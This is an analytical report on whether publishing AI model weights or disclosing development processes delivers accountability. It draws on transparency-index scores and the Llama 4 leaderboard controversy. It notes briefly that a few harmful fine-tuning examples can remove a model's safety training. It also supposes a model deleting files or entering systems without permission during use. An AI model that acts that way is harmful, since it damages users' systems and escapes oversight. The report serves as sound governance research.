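# Process transparency and the release of AI model weights: what accountability each delivers

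## What accountability requires and what weights can and cannot show

A company that builds a large AI model can open itself to outsiders in two ways. It can publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Or it can practise process transparency, which means disclosing what data it trained the model on, how it tested the model, what went wrong and how it decided to release it. The two do not always go together. IBM publishes weights and has also disclosed enough about its training data for outside researchers to replicate it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also publish weights, but *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes all three as "quite opaque".

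Advocates defend both process transparency and the release of model weights as ways to provide accountability. How much either provides depends on what accountability means and on what a person can learn from the weights, which are a file of numbers.

### What a person who downloads the weights can do

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through many layers of multiplication by the model's weights to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that those probabilities fit the training text better. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. The training data shapes the weights, but the weights don't include a list of its sources.

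People who hold the file can still do much that users of a chat website cannot. They can run the model on their own machines, as often as they like, without the developer seeing what they ask. They can record the intermediate values, called activations, that the model computes while producing an answer. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, or store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists both this freedom to adapt and the permanence of release among the properties that set such models apart. A developer can stop distributing a file but cannot revoke existing copies or, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds, ensure that they receive safety updates. Permanence is useful to researchers because developers of closed models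 retire them regularly, and nobody can repeat a study on a model that is no longer available.

The same freedom lets people remove safeguards. A small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They also note that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Many people who can download those models therefore can't run or modify them.

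An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer discloses. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives the Allen Institute for AI as an example of full openness. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or licensed partners, and outsiders can use it only through a service. Nearly every downloadable model is marketed as "open source", which makes these categories harder to tell apart. The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences for open-source software, published its first definition of open-source AI in October 2024. As Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) describe it, the definition requires code, weights and information about the data, so a model released with only its weights does not meet it.

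### What a developer can disclose about its own work

Developers provide process transparency through four groups of documents. Documents about training data let outsiders see what went into the model. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the chat model BloomZ, published a data sheet and detailed papers on how it collected and curated its text. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) compares this with Meta's description of the Llama 2 data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources", which is too vague to show which sources Meta used.

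Developers usually report evaluations in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Google, for example, released the card for Gemini 2.5 late. Stanford HAI reports that the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers in light of Google's public commitments to release such documents. People outside the company knew the card was missing only because Google had promised to publish it.

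Incident disclosure covers what went wrong in testing or in use. A typical example is the serious-incident report required from providers of the riskiest general-purpose models under the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. Providers must send these reports to a regulator but don't have to publish them, so the regulator may learn things that the press never does.

Decision procedures are the rules a company uses to decide whether to release a model's weights. Tse and colleagues propose one that sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights in full. In the yellow zone, it releases them in stages or only to vetted users, and in the red zone, it suspends release. They cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3, released in 2026. Vetted security partners examined the model first, wider access came next, and the company published the weights after finishing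 its safety evaluations. This account gives the order of events but not the partners' findings or who judged the evaluations good enough, and an outsider would need both to dispute the decision.

### Accountability as a relation

People use "accountability" for almost any virtue in an institution, and Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared the word to a dustbin of good intentions. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

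Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the actor must owe an explanation to a particular person or body, so a press release addressed to the world does not qualify. The forum must also be able to ask questions, which excludes a statement that allows none, however frank it is. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, even if none are imposed. For example, a minister whom parliament could dismiss is accountable even in years when parliament is content. The consequences need not be legal. Bad publicity counts, and so does an ombudsman's finding that only another body can enforce.

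On this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because an actor can reveal information without anyone in particular examining it. Uploading weights doesn't explain anything. A voluntarily published system card does explain something, but the developer chooses the topics and can ignore follow-up questions. Bovens was writing about public bodies, mainly European ones, but the definition works well enough for AI developers, which are mostly private companies. The available forums differ, because a company has no parliament above it and much of the scrutiny comes from interest groups and the general public. Bovens doubted whether such groups are full forums, since they often have no way to pass judgement or impose a sanction.

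In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford challenge the idea that being able to see a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Most calls for transparency assume that observing a system brings insight, and that people can use this insight to hold the system to account. Ananny and Crawford find weaknesses at every step. Exposure puts no pressure on those whom shame cannot hurt. Large disclosures can hide the information that matters, and individuals may lack the time or training to find, interpret and act on it. Even complete access can fail. Google's engineers could examine every part of their photo-labelling software and still could not say precisely why it had mislabelled Black people. Publishing weights lets people see inside a model about as fully as any disclosure could, so the warning applies to it with particular force. Ananny and Crawford accept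 that access to a system's code may be necessary, but they argue that it is not enough and that people should examine the whole arrangement of staff, rules and machines.

Three questions follow, and they fit any case of disclosure.

- **What did outsiders learn?** Bovens's relation begins with information. Ananny and Crawford's objection means that only what somebody worked out should count, and not everything that sat on a server waiting for a reader.
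- **Did the developer have to answer?** This asks for a duty to explain and for someone entitled to press the point. A reply that the company could have withheld without cost is a courtesy.
- **What followed?** A fine, a withdrawn product, a corrected document and a lost customer all belong here. Where nothing followed, it matters whether anyone had the power to make something follow.

### Who is asking

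*Transparent to whom?* (2018) argues that holding algorithms accountable requires a critical audience. For AI developers, that audience consists of at least seven groups, with different needs and very different powers.

| Outside actor | What it needs | What it can do to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | The weights or generous access to the model; training data for questions about causes | Publish criticism |
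| Auditors | The model, internal records and staff who will answer questions | Issue an adverse finding that others may act on |
| Journalists | Documents, sources inside the company, a model to try out | Damage its reputation |
| Customers | Test results for their own use of the model; notice of faults and changes | Leave, or claim under a contract |
| People harmed | Evidence that links the harm to the model and to the developer's conduct | Complain or sue |
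| Regulators | Reports in a comparable form and a power to demand more | Order changes or impose fines, where a statute allows it |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties bring or that a judge orders them to produce | Award damages, forbid conduct, compel disclosure |

Published weights are most useful to those at the top of this table. Researchers have the skills to use them but almost no power over the company. Courts and regulators have that power, but they usually want to know what the company did and when. People who have been harmed are in the worst position because they have to rely on researchers' skills and courts' authority.

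### Four questions, two kinds of disclosure

Suppose someone suspects a model of bias, such as marking down job applications that carry a woman's name. With the weights, a tester can submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the name, measure the gap, and let others repeat the experiment on the identical file. The tester also avoids any filters around the model, which is an advantage because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, the safety measures around closed models can make some research impossible. A customer of a closed model could still run a rougher version of this test through the ordinary service, so in this case the weights improve the test but are not necessary for it. The weights also do not explain the result. To find out whether the model copied a bias from its training text or amplified it, a researcher needs the training data to compare with the model's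 behavior. A system card can show whether the developer tested for this bias, and so whether it knew. For anyone who wants to sue, a test of the weights alone may not describe the product that rejected the applicant, because that product also included the employer's instructions and filters.

A novelist can use a model's weights to partially test whether a certain book was in the training data. Models memorise some of the text they train on, so a tester can supply the start of a page and see whether the model continues it nearly word for word, or check the probability it assigns to the true continuation. A long match is strong evidence that the passage was in the data, but it does not show where the developer got it, because a famous passage may have come from reviews and quotation sites. A failure to match proves very little, since a model can train on a book and retain almost none of it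 verbatim. Access to the data itself would settle the question quickly, but a summary might not, because text described as "publicly available" can include a pirated copy.

Model weights cannot show whether managers overruled a warning before launch. Testers might find the flaw in question and argue that any competent check would have caught it, but the weights contain no record of who raised the warning, who read the memo or how the launch date affected the outcome. A published decision procedure helps more, because it establishes what should have happened. But the records that would show a breach are internal, and a company has strong reasons to keep them private. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends legal protection for whistleblowers partly to bring out more than developers choose to disclose. A court order for documents would also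 do this, but more slowly.

The last question is whether the model did harm, such as deleting files or entering a system without permission, while the developer's own staff were using it, before or after release. Someone with the weights might provoke similar behaviour in a laboratory. That would show what the model can do, but not what it did on a particular day, perhaps in an earlier version that the company never published. The evidence for that is in the developer's logs, and will become public only through an incident report, a leak or an investigation. When others use the model after release, the publisher of weights may know less about any harm than a closed developer does, because it cannot by default observe what happens on other people's machines. To fill such gaps, Bommasani and colleagues propose a system for reporting adverse events once models are in use.

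### The dispute over open weights

Kapoor and colleagues argue that public accountability requires transparency, and that wide access to weights lets researchers, auditors and journalists examine a model more deeply than access through a service does. In earlier waves of digital technology, people from the groups that were harmed found problems that developers had missed, and weights let such people test a model without asking anyone for permission. But Kapoor and colleagues caution that weights make some kinds of transparency possible without guaranteeing any, and that they reveal nothing certain about data sources, labour practices, energy use or effects on the world.

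Tse and colleagues go further, writing that open-weight models are "subject to external accountability in a way that closed-weight ..." Outsiders, including regulators and civil society, can compare the developer's claims with what the model does, and red teams (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) can use the same tools as real attackers. Z.AI releases open-weight models and so has an interest in this conclusion, though the framework also describes the benefit as "not automatic" and dependent on outsiders with the skill and coordination to act. By Bovens's standard, the framework describes scrutiny without a duty to answer. That scrutiny is still a real gain, because readers mostly have to trust a test score from a closed developer, but if the weights are published too, a sceptic can rerun the test and the company can neither refuse nor take the evidence back.

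An issue brief from Stanford HAI draws the inference most boldly, crediting open models with "greater transparency and, thereby, accountability." This claim depends heavily on transparency leading to accountability. The brief then immediately discusses models released with their training data, which most open-weight models are not.

Critics write mainly about that gap. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, of Radboud University, examined 40 text generators and 6 image generators that their makers described as open. They graded each on 14 dimensions, including training data, code, documentation and licence, with one point for open, half a point for partial and none for closed. A few systems, including BloomZ, came close to full openness. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered little besides weights, and Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse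 call it open-washing when a company takes credit for openness while withholding whatever would expose it to scientific or legal scrutiny. In their view, Llama earned its reputation by giving away its "most inscrutable element". They also saw a legal incentive for open-washing, because the February 2024 draft of the EU's AI Act that they read excused models under open licences from some of the documentation it required of others.

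The evidence about what companies withheld is strong, because each grade rests on public documents that anyone can check. The claim about motive is an inference, though a plausible one. The scoring weights all dimensions equally, so an easily installed software package counts as much as a full account of the training data, which matters far more for accountability. A high score also measures only disclosure. BigScience disclosed far more than Meta did, but under Bovens's definition, that alone gave it no greater duty to answer for what people found.

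*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit community devoted to running models at home, partly defends the companies. Community members know that training data and code are missing, argue about it openly, and still find the models useful. So the label may deceive fewer people than the critics fear, at least among enthusiasts. But the critics never complained that the models were useless, and a hobbyist who can adapt a model still cannot make its developer explain where the data came from.

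Publishing weights may even make it harder to identify who is accountable. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which a forum struggles to find the person who should answer for an outcome because many people contributed to it. Open weights add contributors, since one party trains the model, another fine-tunes it, a third hosts it and a fourth builds the product. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company that modifies a model significantly takes on the duties of a provider, but Tse and colleagues regard responsibility for harmful modifications as unsettled. Someone injured by a modified copy may find that the developer blames the modifier and that nobody can trace the modifier.

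## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: do developers who release weights disclose more?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard of how much AI companies disclose about their main foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses, such as chatbots. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) produce it with colleagues at Princeton, MIT and Berkeley. They score companies that release weights and companies that don't on the same 100 items, so readers can compare how much the two groups disclose. In the third and latest edition, from December 2025, open-weight developers scored higher on average. But that average depends heavily on IBM, and the three best-known open-weight developers scored below five of the eight closed ones.

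### How the team scores a company

Every item is a yes-or-no question worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the items into three groups. Thirty-four "upstream" items cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and cost. Thirty "model" items cover its design, abilities, risks and release, and 36 "downstream" items cover its use after release and the company's rules and safeguards. For example, a company earns one point for stating how much data it trained on and another for disclosing a policy that protects whistleblowers.

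In 2025 the team asked 23 companies to report on all 100 items for one flagship model. Seven agreed. For six others, the team compiled the reports from the companies' public documents, with help from an AI search agent. Two team members then separately scored all 100 items for each of the 13 companies. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Every company saw its draft scores and could reply. In their replies, companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 items, which raised their scores by an average of almost ten points.

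The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, but these averages are not directly comparable. Fifty-five of the 2025 items are new, only nine are unchanged, and the team reworked the rest, often to make them stricter. The set of companies also changed, and Midjourney and xAI, which share the lowest score of 14, were new in 2025. The researchers searched for evidence themselves in 2023, relied on the companies to supply it in 2024, and combined the two methods in 2025.

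Better evidence of a decline comes from particular companies that stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although its report on Llama 2 had listed the kinds of harmful content it tried to prevent. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years also lost points overall, though the list of scored items had changed.

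### Weights and total scores

The table gives the 2025 totals, along with the number of items each company met in three areas.

| Company | Weights of scored model | Total (of 100) | Model details (of 4) | Risks (of 5) | Monitoring after release (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
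| Google | Closed | 41 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Amazon | Closed | 39 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Closed | 18 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Midjourney | Closed | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five open-weight developers average 50 points and the eight closed ones 35. The medians point the other way, at 32 for open and 37 for closed. Without IBM, the open average drops to 39. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness "correlates with" transparency but isn't sufficient for it. The second half of that is well supported. The first half rests on five companies, two of which score at least twice as much as the other three. (The paper's text is also careless with its averages: it puts DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba at 30 in one passage and 25.3 in another. Their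 totals give 29.7, and the thirteen totals in the table reproduce the published overall average of 40.69.)

In the previous edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), the median open developer scored 5.5 points more than the median closed one. IBM and AI21 Labs put forward closed models in 2024 and open-weight models in 2025; IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, while AI21's fell from 75 to 66. Mistral went from an open-weight model to a closed one, and its score fell from 55 to 18. Meta released weights both times, and its score fell from 60 to 31. The new items in the 2025 edition make all of these comparisons less exact, but there is no sign that a company reliably discloses more once it starts releasing weights. IBM and AI21 already scored above average in 2024, when their flagship models were closed.

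Whom a company sells to predicts its score better than whether it releases its weights. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 and Amazon) average 68, and the other nine average 29. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks, and so wants to know about its data and testing before buying. Some developers told the 2024 team that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a study that includes interviews, likewise found that developers often give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a regulator. This helps explain the gap between IBM and Meta, because people who download weights for free can't put pressure on a company by taking their business elsewhere, as paying customers can. Selling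 to businesses doesn't guarantee a high score, though, since Amazon scored 39.

### What open-weight developers disclose and what they leave out

Open-weight developers are furthest ahead on basic facts about the model. They met 3.2 of the four items on average, compared with 0.5 for closed developers. Amazon, Google and OpenAI met none. Some of this lead comes from the release itself, because anyone who has the file can count the weights and see how the layers fit together. Open-weight developers also get one point automatically, since one of the 100 items is whether the weights are public.

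Developers who release weights disclose some facts that the weights file does not contain. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta stated the size of their training data, and Writer was the only closed developer to do so. DeepSeek disclosed its hardware, who owned it, how long the final training run took and how it divided computing power among its teams. It ranked third on that topic, behind IBM and Writer. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed none of the main environmental figures for training their models.

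These facts are mostly about quantity. DeepSeek and Alibaba each met 17% of the items on where the data came from, and Meta met 33%, the same as Google. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, and only IBM released code that lets outsiders train the model. So a person can know that Llama 4 was trained on an enormous amount of text without being able to trace where it came from.

On risks, the best-known open-weight developers score lower than the leading closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic each met three of the five items, DeepSeek and Meta met one, and Alibaba met none. Publishing weights partly makes up for this, because outsiders can run their own safety tests without waiting for the company's. But they still can't learn which risks the developer tested for before release, or whom it hired to look for them.

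The gap is harder to excuse for monitoring after release. The seven items in that area include rewards for people who report flaws, disclosure of security incidents and misuse, and cooperation with governments. DeepSeek and Alibaba met none of them. Access to the weights helps little here, because they contain no record of incidents. The closed developers xAI and Midjourney also scored zero.

One defence of open-weight developers is that they can't see what people do with a downloaded model. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from the non-profit Partnership on AI, gives this some support. It assessed how well 13 providers publish usage information, support research on social effects, report incidents and share user feedback. According to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, the researchers divided these four practices into 19 processes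 and reviewed more than 150 documents. They found that providers hosting their own services can study how people use a model without compromising privacy, while guidance on reporting the effects of open models is hard to put into practice. Leading providers had made moderate progress on incident reporting and the rest only limited progress, and the public still doesn't know how common serious incidents are.

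However, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta also run their own consumer apps, and they could report on those users as a closed developer does. The difficulty of tracking downloads would make their reports incomplete, but it doesn't explain why none of the three met any of the index's five items on usage data. Anthropic met three of the items, partly by publishing an analysis of a million conversations.

No company disclosed its train-test overlap, which is the share of test questions that also appear in the training data, whether or not it released weights. Developers advertise their models with scores on standard tests, and 12 of the 13 published them. If a model was trained on the questions, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Rerunning the same test on downloaded weights doesn't solve this, because the downloaded copy was trained on the same questions and will get the same inflated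 score. An outsider can write new questions, which is useful but slow, or search the training data, which almost no open-weight developer provides.

### Pretraining disclosure from one release to the next

The index scores one model per company, so it can miss what a developer discloses about its other models. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), an audit from October 2026, covers 41 releases from 17 model families. It uses 24 of the index's 2025 items, all about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. All the models were downloadable, so the audit can't compare open models with closed ones. It separates 27 releases that offered little besides weights from 14 that also gave substantial access to training code and to the data, or enough information to reproduce it.

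The weights-only releases met 5.19 of the 24 items on average, and the fully open ones met 16.07. The highest weights-only score was 10, and the lowest fully open score was 14. Islam and Zaman point out that part of this gap comes from the grouping itself, because they used access to code and data both to sort the releases and to score them. Every fully open release met the items on training code and reproducible data, and no weights-only release met either, which accounts for two points of the gap. Published code also tends to reveal how the developer processed its data. As a rough correction, removing those two items and the three on data processing leaves a gap of about seven points on the other 19, so the sorting does not explain most of the difference.

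The weights-only average may even overstate how much open-weight developers disclose in general. Islam and Zaman normally included a release only if it had an official technical report, and their Llama series stops at Llama 3.1. A release without a report, such as Llama 4, would probably have scored low.

They also compared each release with the next one in its family. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's first three releases in the sample each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Alibaba's Qwen dropped to 3 for two releases and then returned to 5. Llama went from 10 to 6 to 8. Meta's report on the first Llama named its data sources and gave the proportion drawn from each. The Llama 3.1 report described how Meta cleaned and filtered its text in more detail than the Llama 2 report had, but it did not restore the list of sources,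 so the first report is more helpful to a novelist wondering whether a particular book was used.

Even fully open models lost credit for some items. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three items and lost three, including the amount of computing power used in the final training run. The developer may not have withdrawn any information. Islam and Zaman counted older documents only where a developer stated that they still applied to the new model, so adding a sentence to that effect could reverse some of the losses.

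Their scoring was less independent than the index's. An AI model, GPT-5.6, extracted the evidence and proposed scores. Both authors then checked every item, but the second reviewed the existing records rather than scoring afresh, so there is no agreement rate. The series include side branches and grouped variants as well as direct successors. I would put more weight on the named losses, which anyone can check in the reports, than on the exact count of 11.

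### What a point is worth

A company receives a point when it makes a statement that fits an item's wording. The scorers do not check the statement against company records. IBM, for example, estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, and Wan and colleagues concede that outsiders would find such a figure very difficult to estimate. A point also does not show that anybody read the disclosure or could act on it, a weakness that Ananny and Crawford found in transparency generally.

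Yes-or-no scoring also hides how much a reader learns from each disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta earned the point for explaining how it acquires data by citing public data, licensed data and information from its own products. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek scored zero on the same item, although its documents named web pages and e-books as sources for its base model and mentioned licensed data. The two answers are about equally informative to someone looking for a particular source. All items also carry equal weight, so publishing terms of use, which every company did, counts as much as describing the training data well enough for others to reproduce it.

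A developer can earn points for information it doesn't have by saying so and naming the party that holds it. This is reasonable, since it shows outsiders where to ask next, but it favours companies that sell through intermediaries. The developer Writer met all five items on usage data while disclosing that it lacks important information about how its customers use the model.

The method of reporting has a large effect on scores. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the team compiled averaged 25. A company writing its own report can reveal facts that no search would have found, such as how it organises its staff. The companies that wrote their own reports also seem to be more open in general. On six items that a company can meet only by publishing something, such as code or terms of use, they averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5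 for the others.

This could distort the comparison between open and closed developers, so it helps to separate the companies that wrote their own reports from those that didn't. Among those that did, open-weight developers average 64 and closed ones 47. Among the rest, the averages are 29 and 23. Open-weight developers score higher in both groups, but most of their lead in the first again comes from IBM, without which their average falls to 48.5.

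Companies that submit reports choose which model to put forward, and the 2024 team acknowledged that a developer could pick its most transparent one. IBM's $10 million model is small by industry standards, and Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. IBM's score of 95 therefore shows that near-complete disclosure is possible for a commercial model, but not that a company would risk it with a frontier model.

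Some of the scorers have ties to the companies or rules they discuss. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores, according to the paper. Percy Liang co-founded the AI company Together AI and consulted for Microsoft until 2023. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write the EU's Code of Practice, and the paper compares companies that signed the code with those that didn't. The Stanford centres behind the index have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. The paper discloses all of these ties and states that they did not influence the results. Because the team publishes its reasoning for each item, a sceptic can rescore IBM. Five of the eight authors had also co-written *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which defends the benefits of open weights, so one might not expect them to criticise the best-known open-weight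 developers as they do here.

### Whether the index changed what companies do

The strongest evidence of the index's influence comes from 2024, when each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items during the review process. This raised the average score by 14.2 points, to 58. Among the new disclosures, AI21 Labs published its first model card for the model under review, and Writer revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days.

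Some of the new information was less substantial. Several companies gained points by clarifying that they hired no outside workers to prepare data. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about detecting AI-generated content, including that it had withdrawn an earlier detection tool because it was inaccurate.

It is also unclear whether a published ranking shames companies into improving. Bommasani and colleagues point to an audit of face-recognition software in which three companies reduced their errors after researchers exposed them, while two companies not covered by the first audit still performed badly. A similar comparison in the index gives a much weaker result. In 2024, developers that the team had already scored once averaged only about one point more than newcomers. The simplest explanation is that companies disclosed more because the team sent them a detailed questionnaire and argued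 with them about the answers.

That effect continued in 2025 on a smaller scale. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their weights from theft, some of them for the first time because of the index. An earlier study had found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the White House they would secure their weights had published nothing about doing so.

But no company has to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that the share of contacted companies agreeing to submit reports fell from 74% to 30% in a year. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple declined, and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now known as Z.AI, did not respond. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Companies that did engage could still refuse to disclose particular items. Anthropic answered 27 items by saying the information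 was "proprietary", and Google declined to give its computing figures because they might help competitors and people trying to copy its models. Outsiders can at least dispute these reasons, but the researchers have no power to overrule the refusals.

A company that scores poorly on the index risks only bad publicity, and Meta faced no penalty from the index when its score fell by 29 points. The index may matter more for its influence on lawmakers. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition contributed to the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. They expect the Act's compulsory summaries of training data to raise scores in that area, where most companies have been secretive in all three editions.

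## Llama 4: checking a leaderboard claim against the released model

On April 5, 2025, Meta released the weights of two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that this score put Maverick in second place, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the announcement credited the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

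Users noticed the mismatch within days. Interconnects' newsletter article *Llama 4* relayed many complaints that Maverick behaved very differently on LMArena than on other services, even with Meta's recommended instructions. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It also added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

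The rank of 32nd shows that people who downloaded Maverick because of its second place did not get the model that had earned it. This doesn't prove that Maverick was a bad model. The Decoder pointed out that the gaps between models were often marginal, and that the same list put the older Qwen 2.5 above popular models from Anthropic.

### How votes become a rating

A visitor to LMArena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site began as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now called Arena. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that its scores had come to influence billions of dollars of investment.

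LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, because counting wins would favour AI models that happened to meet weak opponents. The method gives each AI model a positive number for its strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, the method assumes that A beats B with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*), so a model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 three times in four. LMArena then picks the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared without meeting, as long as they have opponents in common.

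The site then converts strengths to points on a scale like the one chess players use, where 400 extra points mean ten times the strength. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%.

The rating measures voters' preferences, which presentation can influence. LMArena also offers a ranking with style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. In that ranking, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. Such features therefore explain some of its success, but not most of the gap between second place and 32nd.

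### Private tests and the best of 27

Developers can also enter unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels and see the results privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies used this option, combining several sources that cover two million contests, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private models, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

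Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They attributed another 16 to Meta on LMArena's separate ranking for models that handle images, for a total of 43. These are estimates, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have misattributed some. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and enters its own models on the site. They disclose this, and they published the anonymous labels so that companies could correct the attributions.

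Testing many variants and publishing only the best score can raise a rating even if all the variants are equally good, because each score rests on a limited number of votes and is partly luck. Suppose that 27 variants all deserve a rating of 1400, and that their measured scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer would publish a score of about 1420, which is 20 points more than the variant deserves.

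| Variants tested | Expected gain if luck has a standard deviation of 5 points | Expected gain if it is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

A standard deviation of ten points is realistic for a model with few votes. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different labels, and the two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly ±20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if the margins are 95% intervals. The team also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

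LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the margins of the two identical entries overlap, so the difference between them is only noise. But a developer who keeps the higher score and discards the lower one exploits that noise.

LMArena is more convincing on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues describe the result of their simulation as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65, far more than luck alone produced in Singh and colleagues' own test. LMArena calls the spread they assumed arbitrary and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the left-hand column of the table. It adds that the gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote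 on the released model.

LMArena also defends private testing on the grounds that it helps developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the developer then releases that model. But Meta advertised one version and released another, so new votes on the downloadable model could not have corrected the experimental one's score. Luck probably explains little of the 30-place fall, which happened mainly because the two versions were different models.

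The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only favoured companies knew they could test many variants, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena replies that any developer could test many variants if the site had capacity, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. But LMArena also promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy did not make this clear.

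Another of their disputes is over the meaning of "open". LMArena puts open models' share of the site's data at 40.9% and rejects a figure of about 9%, which covers only fully open models. Singh and colleagues estimate another 29.7% for open-weight models, which brings the total close to LMArena's.

### Where each fact came from

With the released weights, outsiders could establish that the downloadable Maverick did not perform like the advertised one. They never had the advertised version's weights, so they compared the models' answers instead of the weights themselves, and LMArena compared votes. Meta's announcement also helped by calling the advertised version "experimental", and LMArena later confirmed that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

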